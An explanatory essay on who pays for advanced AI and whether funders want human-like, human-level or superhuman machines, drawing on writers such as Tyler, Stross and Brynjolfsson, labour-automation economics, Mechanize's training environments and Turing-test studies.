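# Who Funds Machine Intelligence, and Whether They Want It Human-Like or Superhuman

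## The question, the terms and the early predictions

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that tries to make machines do things that take intelligence when people do them, such as following speech, planning a route or proving a theorem. The most capable systems cost a great deal in hardware, electricity and skilled labour, so whoever pays for them has a large say in what the builders attempt. The funders include technology companies, specialised AI laboratories, investors, trading firms, intelligence agencies and armed forces. Customers in turn fund the companies by buying their products. These funders do not all want the same machine. An insurer may want software that settles routine claims about as well as a clerk does. A trading firm profits by being right sooner than its rivals, so it gains very little from a machine no better than theirs.

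If developers build the AI that someone will pay for, will it resemble people and take over their jobs one at a time, or will it outperform everybody? Writers on the future of AI disagreed about this long before there was much AI to sell. Tim Tyler, in *Superintelligence*, a video talk from about 2009, expected search companies or stock-market traders to finance machines far cleverer than people. The science-fiction novelist Charlie Stross, in *Three arguments against the singularity* (2011), expected that hardly anyone would want such machines. Tyler and Stross were partly talking about different things, and we can see where by separating the possible meanings of "as intelligent as a human".

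### Resemblance, ability and size of job

A machine can match a human in at least three respects: resemblance, ability and scope of work. *Human-like AI* behaves or works as a person does, whatever its level of ability. *Human-level AI* performs about as well as a competent person on the tasks in question, while *superhuman AI* outperforms the best people, either in one field (narrow) or in most fields (general). A *human-sized agent* is an AI agent (a program that pursues a goal through a series of actions) whose scope is roughly one worker's job, but its owner can copy it.

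Some illustrative cases show how freely these properties combine:

| System | Resemblance to people | Level of ability | Size of job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess program | Low | Superhuman, in one field | One game at a time |
| Chatbot sold as a companion | High, in manner | Below human level on many tasks | One conversation |
| Agent that settles insurance claims | Low, apart from its letters | Human-level | One clerk's job |
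| System that schedules every power station in a country | Low | Superhuman, in one field | Far more than one person's job |

Chess programs are the oldest commercial example of superhuman ability without a human-like personality. William Hertling, another science-fiction writer, observed in 2014 that software on ordinary hardware had outplayed the strongest human players since 2005.

General superhuman AI is called *superintelligence*. Tyler's *How long before superintelligence?* defined it as an agent "vastly smarter than a human in most domains". Companies use the word more loosely, so its meaning depends on who is using it.

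*Automation* is using AI to do a task in place of a person, and *augmentation* is using it to make a person more productive or able to do something new. A *capped task* is one where performance beyond "good enough" earns nothing more. For example, once a machine reads postcodes as accurately as a sorting office needs, a more accurate machine brings in no extra revenue. In a *contest*, the reward depends on doing better than rivals, and a small lead can be worth a great deal. A developer first pays to train a model, by adjusting it on large amounts of data, and then pays for *inference*, which is running the trained model to get answers or actions. Running an extra copy of an agent adds to the cost of inference but not of training.

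### Three forms of superintelligence

In a 2014 book that shares its title with Tyler's talk, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms that superintelligence could take, which *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, summarises. A *speed superintelligence* does what a human mind does, only much faster. A *quality superintelligence* can do intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot; Bostrom compared the gap with the one between humans and other animals. A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller intellects working together, and its owner can improve it by adding members or organising them better. Each form suits different tasks, though Bostrom held that any of them could eventually produce the others.

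The collective form matters most for the economics because copying a modest product many times can produce a very large result. A firm that buys one human-sized agent gets the equivalent of one worker. If it then runs fifty thousand copies, it has a workforce that no rival could hire and train in an afternoon. The copies start with the same skills and, if the design allows it, can share goals and memories. Hertling made the same point with chess. He put the number of very strong human players in the hundreds or low thousands, against millions of computers able to run the best program, so machines have far more total chess-playing capacity than people. He said these figures were guesses, but the argument does not need exact ones.

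How much the copies can do together depends on how much of the work can be divided among them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project would take one competent person 100 hours, of which 90 can be split into independent pieces and 10 must be done in sequence. Ninety copies of a human-sized agent, working at human speed, would finish the divisible part in one hour and the whole project in 11. A million copies would still need more than 10 hours, while a single agent working a hundred times faster than a person would need one hour. Communication would slow the copies further, because they would spend part of their time telling each other what they had done.

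Human organisations offer some evidence on how groups scale, but people disagree about what it shows. In the discussion under the reading-group guide, one commenter reported that significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists rose by perhaps as much, so total output hardly changed. He blamed organisation, because scientists cannot read, or even notice, most of what other scientists produce. An experimental physicist replied that the easy discoveries are made first, and described how each experiment on graphene, a one-atom-thick sheet of carbon, had been far harder than the one before. He also asked whether anyone believed that science cut back to its size in the 1700s would progress as fast as it does now. The physicist's argument is stronger. A list of "significant" advances tends to include only the few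 most striking from each period, so it will look flat even when scientists are discovering much more. Still, the exchange is a reason not to assume that ten times the agents will give ten times the result.

Companies are the other obvious test. In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, an essay from about 2014, Ramez Naam counted them as already far more intelligent than humans. His favourite example was the chip maker Intel, which combines tens of thousands of people with a vast number of processors to design better processors. Tyler argued that a company is often only as smart as its smartest employee, and that no company is clever across a wide enough range of problems to qualify as superintelligent. Both observations can be true. No single engineer could design a modern processor, but having more employees may help very little with a question that needs one good idea. A crowd of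 identical copies has a further handicap, since much of a human team's strength comes from its members knowing different things.

Many copies of a human-level agent can be superhuman as a group even if no copy is better than a competent person. A buyer can therefore get superhuman output without asking for a superhuman machine. Such a group doesn't necessarily meet Bostrom's definition of collective superintelligence, which EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* reproduces. That definition requires performance far beyond any current cognitive system across many very general domains, and fifty thousand copies working as claims clerks would be superhuman only at processing claims.

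### Tyler's driving problem

Tyler asked who would deliberately pay for superintelligence. Most of his talks and essays on the subject are undated. *The Awakening Marketplace*, a companion essay on his website, cites a trader's earnings for 2007, so it cannot be much older than 2008. His *Ultimate Encephalization Quotient*, a talk in the same format, is dated 2 August 2009. A reasonable guess for the group is about 2009.

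Tyler's central notion was the *driving problem*, the problem whose solution pays for a technology's development. It may differ from the technology's main later use. Nuclear power came out of the effort to build a bomb. Water power, on his account, began with ancient Greeks who wanted to grind grain. Some inventions, such as penicillin, have no driving problem because people discovered them by accident. He thought superintelligence was unlikely to arise that way, and he used three clues to look for its driving problem.

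He first argued that the research would need large budgets. He also estimated that researchers with supercomputers would get the necessary hardware about ten years before those with desktop machines. That favours governments and big companies over lone researchers.

Tyler next considered the speed of testing. A developer who can build a version, try it and build the next one within a day learns faster than one who has to wait for a robot to cross a room. He therefore expected intelligent machines to develop on the internet or, better still, inside an artificial world such as the board game Go, where a program can play as fast as the computer runs. Go also provides what developers now call a *checkable reward*, a training signal from an automatic test of the result, because its rules determine who won. Proof checkers provide such a reward in mathematics, and a program's tests provide one in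 software.

However, even purely digital development can be slow. Hertling imagined an AI that occupies 10,000 computers and wants to try out 1,000 improvements to itself. If each idea takes ten hours of training, one hour of assessment and one hour to check that nothing else has got worse, testing them all takes 12,000 hours, or about 1.4 years. The owner could shorten this only by running several such AIs in parallel, and the first one would be too large for that.

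Tyler's remaining clue was what he called the core problem. He argued that a machine is not superintelligent until it designs machines better than people do, and that progress should speed up once machines do most of the designing. On this view, Go and the stock market are distractions, and researchers would do better to work directly on a program that takes a description of a problem and produces the circuitry or code to solve it.

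Whether progress would really speed up is a separate dispute, and Naam stated the doubt most clearly, with a calculation. If the difficulty of designing an intelligence grows with the square of the intelligence wanted, a machine twice as intelligent as the team that built it can design a successor √2 times as intelligent as itself, a gain of about 40 per cent. The next gain is 19 per cent, and later gains keep shrinking. The combined gain is 2 raised to the power ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …, which never exceeds 2, so intelligence levels off at twice that of the first machine. The arithmetic is right, but the result depends almost entirely on the square, which Naam borrowed by analogy from approximate methods in computational chemistry. With an exponent of 1.1, intelligence levels off at about a thousand times that of the first machine. Naam granted that a nearly linear problem would behave differently,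 and nobody knew then which exponent to use. Even without a runaway process, one doubling that rivals lack may be well worth paying for in a contest.

Tyler saw that his clues conflicted. Trading can produce cash, and a Go program can bring in some money, but a tool for writing programs was in his experience "extremely challenging to sell". The most profitable work seemed to lead least directly to superintelligence. He resolved the conflict by concluding that money would largely determine which organisation built the first superintelligence, while the need for quick tests and for machines that design machines would shape how that organisation worked.

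On that basis he ranked search companies first, because they had the computers and the research budgets and because every gain in understanding improves a search engine. Stock-market traders came next, since they can profit directly from better judgement, followed by conglomerates with interests in many markets. He found it hard to imagine a government department getting there first, despite the intelligence agencies' computing power. He was not firm about this order. *The Awakening Marketplace* gives traders the most attention and describes a superintelligence emerging from the stock market as a fairly probable outcome.

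That essay also considers a "super-programmer" as a possible driving problem, but treats it as an implementation detail because programs must ultimately do something for somebody. This argument is weak because if customers will pay for programming itself, the same product serves both money and the core problem, and the conflict between them largely disappears.

In *On General Machine Intelligence Strategies*, Tyler bet on superhuman machines and gave human-like ones hardly any chance. He argued that computers had succeeded in the economy by avoiding competition with people. Human labour is fairly cheap and human brains are good at recognising patterns, so businesses bought machines for what people do badly: storing enormous records, calculating fast and never getting bored. In the terms given above, he expected augmentation to be profitable before automation. His future search engines and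 trading systems would be "utterly inhuman entities" in roles that no person could fill. They would start narrow, which he compared to the thin tip of a wedge, because a project with a specific mission can pay its bills. They would broaden only because excellence at search or investment requires a wide understanding of the world.

### The argument that nobody would pay

Stross agreed with him about the human-like machine but drew the opposite conclusion. He argued against the *singularity*, the idea that machines more intelligent than people will improve themselves so quickly that human history breaks off. Boing Boing's *Skeptical take on Singularity* brought his essay to a wider audience in June 2011.

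Stross argued that superintelligence, if it comes, will come by way of human-equivalent AI. Human intelligence grew out of human bodies and survived because it helped primates survive. Someone who has spent heavily on a machine wants it to work, and has no use for the sleep, laziness or private motives that come with primate intelligence. In his view, builders will therefore leave those out, which makes human-equivalent AI, and anything beyond it, unlikely. Stross did not want a self-driving car that argued with him about where to go, or a robot housekeeper that watched television all day. He expected machines with the intelligence "of the serving hand rather than the commanding brain".

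Naam applied the point to investment, listing a "huge lack of incentive" among the obstacles to what he called strong AI. By this he meant minds that are sentient (able to feel and experience), self-aware and driven by their own goals. Google Search was probably the most profitable AI in the world, he wrote, and nothing in it was moving towards sentience, because sentience would bring the company no advantage. Building a sentient machine would take a research project of unknown length and unlimited expense "for no obvious outcome". It would also raise moral problems, since its owner would have to ask whether switching it off was murder, and few investors would welcome the question. The novelist Bruce Sterling likewise argued that "A Singularity has no business model" in remarks on Edge, a website for essays by scientists and writers.

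This is persuasive as an observation about customers, since hardly anybody wants a car that refuses to enter certain neighbourhoods. It fails as an argument against superintelligence because "human-equivalent" changes its meaning halfway through. The claim that superintelligence must come by way of human-equivalent AI is plausible only if the term refers to ability, while the claim that nobody will pay for human-equivalent AI is plausible only if it refers to resemblance, in particular to moods and an independent will. Together, the two claims therefore imply nothing about how capable a machine people will buy. Naam himself foresaw "lots of demand" for an AI secretary that could take complicated instructions, carry them out and deal with other people on its owner's behalf. Such an agent would have roughly human abilities, but he said explicitly that it would not need to be sentient.

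The link might still hold if a machine cannot understand language, take a hint or drive a car unless it is conscious and has a will of its own. A commenter on Stross's essay raised this possibility but observed that it looked less and less likely, since machines could already do half the things on the usual list with no sign of consciousness. Even if it were true, it would not help Stross. If useful ability required a will, everyone who paid for the ability would also be paying for the will, whether they wanted it or not, so there would again be an incentive to build machines that have one.

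Hertling disputed the premise. He wrote that billions of dollars were already going into general AI, citing the American BRAIN project and the European Human Brain Project. Both were chiefly neuroscience programmes, so they are poor evidence. He also reported that more than half of a conference audience said they would like Data, the android from *Star Trek*, as a friend, but a show of hands among people who attend such conferences proves little about the market. His remark about initiative is more useful. A passenger wants the car to find a quicker route and avoid an accident without being told, and a company wants its customer-service agent to please the customer while keeping costs down. The car and the agent both need goals and some freedom in pursuing them. But the goals are the buyer's, so this falls short of the independent will that Stross and Naam had in mind. It is harder to say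 how much initiative a developer can give a machine without also giving it some of that will, and neither side had evidence on this.

The economist Robin Hanson replied to Stross in *Stross on Singularity* and disagreed with him less than the essay's tone suggested. He wrote that most thoughtful believers in a singularity would probably accept that people who write an AI by hand will make it solicitous and leave out human failings where they can. But he argued that knowing AIs will differ from people in many ways "says little on the key issues" of when they will appear, how fast they will improve, how concentrated the growth will be and what it will do to the world economy. This seems right, and it applies to investment as much as to forecasting. A pension fund or ministry weighing an AI project will ask what the machine can do, by when and at what price, and will consider whether it has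 moods only as a possible defect.

Companies did pay to build general models, which they trained on broad collections of text, images and code. The most capable of these at a given date are called *frontier models*. Several of the companies now say their aim is superintelligence. Tyler was right to expect the money to come from large firms, and Google, a search company, is among the leaders. But he had the order wrong, because the broad models came first and developers have been adapting them to particular jobs ever since.

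## Replacing paid work

A developer who adapts a general model to a particular job must first find a job that someone will pay for, and the easiest place to look is among the jobs employers already pay people to do. An employer of clerks, accountants and programmers has already decided that their work is worth the cost, knows roughly what good work looks like, and has budgeted for it. A developer who offers the same work for less has little to explain. A machine that does something nobody has done before may be worth far more, but its developer has to find out who wants it and what they will pay.

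### The $60 trillion market

Mechanize, a start-up in San Francisco, made this argument more bluntly than most. In *Announcing Mechanize Inc*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) measured their market by workers' total pay, which was about $18 trillion a year in the United States and about $60 trillion worldwide. They called this market "absurdly large" and set out to enable "the full automation of the economy". All three came from Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI. Their bet, which is disputed, was that most of the value would come from ordinary work rather than from "geniuses in a data center". Dyos (2025), in *A tech founder is getting skewered online*, quoted Besiroglu as saying that the company would focus first on white-collar work, since manual work would need robots.

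Mechanize builds simulated workplaces, known as training environments, but does not train models itself. It sells the environments to the leading AI laboratories, whose models work inside them. The simulated desktop contains email, the messaging program Slack, coding tools and a web browser, according to Tech Newsday's *San Francisco Firm Says It Out Loud* (2025). For programming, each environment combines an instruction, working code and a grader that decides whether the agent has done the task, according to Dina's *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup to catch up* (2026). The laboratory can use the grades as a checkable reward in training.

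The founders wanted their environments to cover much more than this, including long tasks with no clear measure of success, work that needs other people's cooperation, and interruptions that upset the plan. An agent must handle all of these to fill a whole position instead of helping the person who holds it. Work of this kind is also much harder to grade automatically than code, which is why Mechanize began with software.

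Mechanize's early backers included Nat Friedman, a former head of GitHub, Patrick Collison of Stripe, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Earlier in 2026, the company said it had raised $9.1 million at a valuation of $500 million. In August, Dina reported that Google was discussing a deal worth more than $1.5 billion to hire some of Mechanize's roughly 35 staff and license its technology non-exclusively. According to IT之家's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026), a Chinese report based on Business Insider's, Google had completed the deal by 12 September. Besiroglu had moved to Google DeepMind, and more than ten engineers had reportedly gone with him. The rest of the company was expected to continue under a new chief executive. The final price is unclear.

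At $1.5 billion, Google would have paid over $40 million for each person on the staff. That price is weak evidence for the $60 trillion figure, because it reflected competition between laboratories at least as much as any employer's savings on wages. IT之家 noted that Google's recent models had been disappointing at programming and that the company wanted to catch up with its rivals OpenAI and Anthropic.

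Other investors are nevertheless making the same bet on ordinary jobs. Fortune (2026) reported that the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had led a $43 million investment in Deeptune, which simulates the daily work of accountants, customer-support staff and the engineers who keep software running. One of the individual investors was the chief executive of Mercor, another AI start-up. Mercor bought Deeptune in July (Riley, 2026, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*).

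Total wages overstate what any of these sellers could earn, most obviously because much work is physical. Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work* cites an estimate that people could do 37 per cent of American jobs from home, and that these jobs account for about 46 per cent of wages. That share of Mechanize's $18 trillion is around $8 trillion, which is what remains for agents without bodies. This figure is generous, because an agent can't necessarily do every job that a person can do from home.

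Price matters even more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bookkeeper costs a firm $60,000 a year and an agent can do the same work for $3,000 worth of computing. If only one company sells such an agent, it can charge nearly $60,000. If several companies sell equally good ones, they will undercut each other until the price is not far above $3,000. AI sellers then receive only about 5 per cent of what the bookkeeper was paid. The employer keeps the rest at first, but may have to pass it on to customers once competing employers have bought agents too. Wages will also fall if enough bookkeepers are looking for work, which would reduce what even a monopolist could charge.

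Lower prices could also increase demand. A corner shop that could never afford a bookkeeper might spend $3,000 on an agent, so cheap agents could end up doing more bookkeeping than people ever did. Customers might therefore spend more than the current wage bill, though the wage bill is not a forecast of revenue. Perhaps the figure appeals to investors because it could be far too high and still imply a large market, since one per cent of $60 trillion is $600 billion a year.

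### When a machine gets the task

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo model how firms divide work between people and machines. They treat production as a collection of tasks that either a worker or a machine can perform. A worker who earns *w* an hour and completes *l* units of a task in that time costs *w/l* per unit. A machine that costs *r* an hour and completes *k* units costs *r/k* per unit. The firm automates the task when *r/k* is less than *w/l*. It may therefore choose a machine that is less capable than the worker if the machine is cheap enough, or reject a more capable one that is too expensive.

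The automatic telephone exchange is a historical example of a machine replacing paid work. *The Turing Transformation* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2023) retells the story of its inventor, a nineteenth-century American undertaker. He allegedly suspected the local switchboard operator, who was married to a competing undertaker, of sending his calls to her husband. His switch spread around the world and almost eliminated a job that had once employed more than 200,000 Americans. The switch could not converse, and a telephone company had no reason to pay for that ability because it only needed calls to be connected correctly.

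Modern agents sometimes fail, so a firm must also count the cost of checking and repairing their work. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a person charges $400 for a task. An agent costs $15 to run, and a person charges $40 to check the result. If the agent fails, a person redoes the whole task for $400. With a success rate of *p*, the expected cost is therefore $15 + $40 + (1 − *p*) × $400.

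| Agent's success rate | Expected cost of the task | Saving against $400 |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | $395 | $5 |
| 50% | $255 | $145 |
| 70% | $175 | $225 |
| 95% | $75 | $325 |
| 100% | $55 | $345 |

Two features of this example help explain what developers build. The agent starts to pay for itself at a success rate just under 14 per cent, so a buyer may want it long before it is as good as a person. This assumes, optimistically, that the check catches every failure and that the delay does no harm. Raising the success rate from 70 to 95 per cent saves $100 a task, but going from 95 to 100 per cent saves only $20 more, because the cost cannot fall below $55. A rational buyer would therefore pay at most $20 more per task for the perfect agent, however intelligent it was. This is a capped task, and an agent of roughly human ability can provide most of its value.

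The $55 floor applies only while the firm keeps checking the agent's work. If an unnoticed failure costs $2,000, skipping the check saves money once the agent succeeds more than 97.5 per cent of the time, and the cost can eventually approach the $15 it takes to run the agent. Employers therefore have a reason to keep paying for fewer mistakes at the same job well after the agent becomes useful, though the gain is still bounded.

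How much the saving benefits society depends partly on its size. Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that automation pushes workers out of some tasks, but the saving makes the economy richer, which raises demand for labour in other tasks. New kinds of work can raise that demand further. If the saving is tiny, the workers lose their tasks and get almost nothing in return. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this "so-so" automation, and self-service checkouts are a common example.

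In the table, the agent with a success rate of 15 per cent is a so-so technology. People still do $380 worth of checking and repair, so they lose $20 of paid work per task while the firm gains $5. With the agent that succeeds 95 per cent of the time, people lose $340 and the firm gains $325. The better agent displaces far more labour, but nearly all of the lost pay becomes a saving that somebody can spend. Acemoglu and Restrepo were therefore more worried by mediocre machines than by brilliant ones, though the saving does little for the person who was earning the $400.

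### The Turing Trap

Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford University, accepts that automation can be enormously beneficial but thinks the incentives favour it too strongly. *The Turing Trap* (Brynjolfsson, 2022) takes its name from Alan Turing's 1950 imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. By "human-like" AI he means AI that reproduces what people can already do, so a claims agent with no personality would count. He argues that as such machines improve, workers lose the ability to bargain over pay, and then much of their political influence. A government could still tax the owners and share out the proceeds, but people whose work nobody needs would be in a poor position to insist on it. He calls this a trap because people who have lost power can no longer do anything to regain it.

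Brynjolfsson gives different reasons why researchers, managers and politicians focus too much on machines that imitate people. Researchers have spent decades answering philosophers who listed things computers would never do, such as playing chess or translating languages. A professor who needs a project for a graduate student can also choose something people already do, since that proves it is possible and suggests it is useful. Yet he thinks it is often easier and more valuable to build a machine that is superhuman at something new than one that matches ordinary people at everyday tasks.

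Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found the same bias in how researchers test AI. Researchers conventionally count a problem as solved when a system working alone beats a human baseline. Kulveit and colleagues want more tests of people and AI working together. They cite a study in which making an AI more accurate on its own could make the combined team less effective, because people found the AI harder to predict. They concede that such tests are slower and more expensive, because researchers must recruit and coordinate people. If Tyler is right about quick tests, a laboratory will improve how well an agent works alone much faster than how well it works with people.

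According to Brynjolfsson, managers find it simplest to replace a person with a machine and leave the rest of the business unchanged. They can compare the two directly on a known task. Labour is the largest item in almost every company's budget, and a company can cut costs on its own, whereas a new product depends on customers. Investors like a business that can grow without hiring. Companies also have more reason to invest in machines than in training, because employees can take their new skills to a competitor.

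Brynjolfsson thinks this often makes managers aim too low. He imagines Daedalus, the craftsman of Greek legend, automating every job in ancient Greece, from herding sheep to bleeding the sick. The Greeks would have had leisure and plenty of clay pots, but terrible medicine. Most of the value created since then has come from new goods and services, and 60 per cent of people now work in occupations that did not exist in 1940. His modern example is Amazon, which could have put robot cashiers in bookshops but instead changed how people find and buy books.

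The example of Daedalus is not decisive, because it assumes that machines take over the work of the time and that nobody uses them to invent anything. Barnett and colleagues expect the full automation of labour to bring new goods and services "that we can't even imagine today". An automated workforce that included inventors would have produced new goods as well as clay pots. The example is a good argument against automating only today's routine jobs, but it leaves open whether people would have any part in the new ones.

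Brynjolfsson's evidence on whole jobs is in tension with his warning about the trap. He notes that an AI which reads mammograms better than a radiologist still cannot do the other 26 tasks in the job, and that he and two colleagues found no occupation out of 950 in which machine learning could do everything. That result dates from 2018, so it is a poor guide to recent agents. But if it still held, people in those occupations would remain indispensable, and the trap would be less frightening. This tension is partly resolved because a machine can reduce the number of people an employer needs without fully replacing any one of them. A hospital might keep its current radiologists but hire fewer new ones.

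His strongest argument is that employers don't bear all the harm automation causes. A company that dismisses a thousand workers counts the wages it saves but not the damage to their families and their town. It will therefore automate in some cases where the total loss exceeds the gain, even if every manager calculates perfectly.

Besiroglu, by contrast, told TechCrunch that wages would rise because people would be more valuable in complementary roles that AI cannot perform. This is hard to reconcile with his company's aim of automating everything, which would leave no such roles. He added that people also have income from rents, dividends and welfare, a point that Mechanize's *Life after work* develops. It argues that most families own some assets and that in a vastly richer world even a small amount of capital should pay for a comfortable retirement, although people who own almost nothing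 might be in serious trouble. Brynjolfsson's objection applies most strongly to these people, who would depend on welfare and have no bargaining power.

### How taxes favour the machine

Governments strengthen the incentive to automate by taxing labour more heavily than capital. In Brynjolfsson's example, two ventures each use AI to make a billion dollars in profit, one with a thousand employees and the other with none. Both owe corporate tax, but only the first owes payroll taxes, and its employees also pay income tax. The United States equalised the top tax rates on labour and capital income in 1986. By 2021 the top federal rate was 37 per cent on wages and 20 per cent on long-term capital gains, and owners could also defer the tax on their gains.

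Acemoglu and Restrepo, working with Andrea Manera, concluded that the American tax system encourages more automation than is good for society. In another invented example, a worker would do a job for $95 before tax and a machine would do it for $100. If taxes add 20 per cent to the cost of the worker and 5 per cent to the cost of the machine, the worker costs $114 and the machine $105. The firm then automates the job even though the machine uses more resources, which makes this worse than so-so automation.

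It is harder to say how much this matters for an AI agent. A company that rents an agent owns no equipment and can normally deduct the fee from its profits, as it does wages. The tax relief on capital goes first to the data centre's owner, and the customer benefits only if competition lowers the fee. Charges on wages still favour the agent directly. But if the agent costs a twentieth as much as the worker, no plausible change in tax rates would alter the company's decision.

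### When automation helps other workers

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb accept that a Turing Trap is possible but doubt that automation usually leads to one. Many jobs combine a task that takes rare skill with another that almost anyone can do. When a machine takes over the skilled task, people without the skill can enter the occupation.

They use London taxi drivers as an example. Since 1865 these drivers have had to pass a test on the city's streets that usually takes three or four years of study. Digital maps now give anyone with a phone the same ability. Taxi drivers' wages fell as a result, but Uber and Lyft could offer work to almost anyone with a car. The United States had about 200,000 professional taxi and limousine drivers in 2018, and by 2023 more than ten times as many people drove for Uber alone. The maps automated taxi drivers' most valuable task and augmented the abilities of everyone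 else who could drive.

In the formal model, production requires two tasks, and output depends on whichever the firm does less of. In an invented example, one person can both navigate and drive, produces $100 a day, and may be able to bargain for nearly all of it. Two others can only drive, which is useless on its own, so they earn $40 a day elsewhere. Software then takes over the navigation. All three can now drive all day, and each produces $120, after some efficiency is lost because one person no longer does both tasks. The software costs $24 per driver, which leaves $96. If firms have to compete for drivers, the skilled worker's pay falls from as much as $100 to $96, while the other two go from $40 to $96. Total pay rises from at most $180 to $288.

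If the skilled driver had been the only worker, labour as a whole would have lost. Acemoglu had studied that case, which Agrawal and colleagues regard as the true Turing Trap. They also found that firms can use the possibility of automation to bargain down skilled workers' pay, even if they never adopt the machine. The effect on workers therefore depends on who had the automated skill and how many others could do the rest of the job if given the chance. An engineer who tries to replace people may end up helping more of them than one who tries to assist experts, because a tool that augments a few highly paid specialists can make incomes less equal.

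This is a good reply to anyone who wants to sort research projects into harmful automation and beneficial augmentation, but a much weaker one to Mechanize. The two unskilled drivers gain because driving still needs a person, and a self-driving car would remove their advantage as well. The more of a worker's job an agent does, the less is left for anyone else, and the human-sized agent is meant to do all of it.

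### What workers want and what agents have done

Employers and workers do not want the same tasks automated. In 2025, Yijia Shao and colleagues at Stanford asked 1,500 workers about 844 tasks in 104 occupations, and had AI experts judge which of the tasks an agent could do. Workers welcomed automation for 46 per cent of the tasks, mostly tedious ones. The researchers then matched start-ups backed by Y Combinator, an American start-up investor, to the same list of tasks. About 41 per cent of the matches were to tasks that workers did not want to hand over. One explanation is that the customers for workplace agents are usually employers, who may be keenest to automate the work that their staff would like to keep.

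People who choose for themselves how to use an AI split about evenly between automation and augmentation. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, classifies samples of Claude conversations for its Economic Index. It counts a conversation as automation if the user largely hands the task over, and as augmentation if the user learns from Claude or works through the task with it. The 2026 edition that Kulveit and colleagues cite puts augmentation at 52 per cent, up from 47 per cent in 2025. This is some evidence against a steady shift towards replacement.

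However, a chat window encourages people to work with Claude through conversation. In September 2025, when chat use was split almost evenly between automation and augmentation, Anthropic reported that about three-quarters of use by businesses that had built Claude into their own software was automation. The index also counts exchanges, not money or jobs. A lawyer who drafts contracts with Claude's help is augmenting her work, but if she then does the work of three people, her firm may not replace the next two who leave.

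Software development is the best test of what happens when agents take over a large part of a job, because developers were among the first to use agents and their work leaves records. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers who had not. It measured activity in commits, the saved changes a programmer makes to a body of code. Tools that complete a line of code, along with whatever else the developers were doing, raised commits by 40 per cent. Adding interactive agents brought the total effect to 140 per cent, and autonomous agents brought it to 180 per cent.

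Most of that gain did not reach customers. Developers started only 50 per cent more projects and released 30 per cent more software. In four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found a moderate rise in the number of new apps but no rise in total use. Commits are an imperfect measure because an agent may save its work more often than a person does. Matching also cannot remove every difference between early adopters and other developers. Neither problem seems likely to explain such a large gap between code written and software released.

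Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the steps that people still perform. They estimate that the *elasticity of substitution* between AI and human effort, a measure of how easily one can replace the other, is 0.25. At zero, the two would be useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, while at a high value they would be nearly interchangeable. In the standard formula, if the two start with equal weight, an elasticity of 0.25 means that doubling the AI's contribution raises output by about 21 per cent, and increasing it without limit raises output by only 26 per cent. The equal weights are illustrative, but any similar figure also gives a ceiling.

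An agent that writes nearly all of a programmer's code is worth much less than nearly all of the programmer's salary, because someone still has to decide what to build, check the code and release it. Once agents write most of the code, these remaining steps limit output, so the next gain comes from automating them. An AI developer that sells a coding tool by reference to wages therefore has a growing incentive to turn it into an agent that can do the whole job.

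## Why some buyers pay for machines that seem human

An employer who buys an agent to do a whole job cares about the work and would accept a machine with no personality. Other buyers want a machine that resembles a person. A lonely person may pay for a chatbot that is pleasant company even if it provides less information than a search engine. A company may want software that can use the same screens as its staff, and a household may prefer a robot that climbs stairs to one that needs a ramp. Each of these buyers could also choose a less human-like design, which is sometimes the better buy.

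### How cheaply a machine can pass for a person

It now costs developers very little to make a model seem human. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) asked people to exchange text messages with two partners at once, one human and one machine, and then say which was human. The judges were American undergraduates and paid online participants, and each of the 1,023 games lasted up to five minutes. Some models received only some background information and an instruction to convince the judge that they were human. Others also received the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

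| System | Games in which the judge took it for the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1, with persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1, without persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, without persona | 36% |
| ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o, without persona | 21% |

GPT-4.5 was equally capable with and without the persona, so the instructions alone raised the share of games in which judges took it for the human from 36 to 73 per cent. Judges made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. Not knowing something was one of the more reliable signs that a partner was human. A developer who wants a machine to pass as human therefore has to hide some of its abilities, which employers have little reason to pay for.

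When Jones and Bergen repeated the five-minute experiment with 15-minute games, judges still chose GPT-5 over the real person 59 per cent of the time, against 17 per cent for ELIZA. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a model to do worse in Finnish, because developers have less Finnish text to train on and everyday speech differs a good deal from the written language. They had ChatGPT 5.2 write its own persona, and in 36 games the judges' final verdicts were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided 3 times. In 23 exchanges a judge cited colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author, and only two of those judgements were correct. With only 36 games, though, the judges' true rate of picking out the human could still be about two in three.

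People still seem to detect machines more often in speech than in text. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), people who judged spoken dialogues were right about 73 per cent of the time. Their task differed from that in the text experiments, so the results aren't directly comparable.

These tests measure whether a machine can deceive someone, which matters to a fraudster and perhaps to a call centre. Jones and Bergen argue that machines that can do this could replace people unnoticed in the parts of a job that consist of brief conversations. Subscribers to a companion app already know it is a machine, so its developer doesn't need to deceive them but does have to please them for months.

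### Companions, tutors and customer service

People use companion chatbots heavily. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites figures showing that Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters, receives 20,000 queries a second, or a fifth of Google Search's volume. It also cites an estimate that users spend about four times as long with companion chatbots as with ChatGPT.

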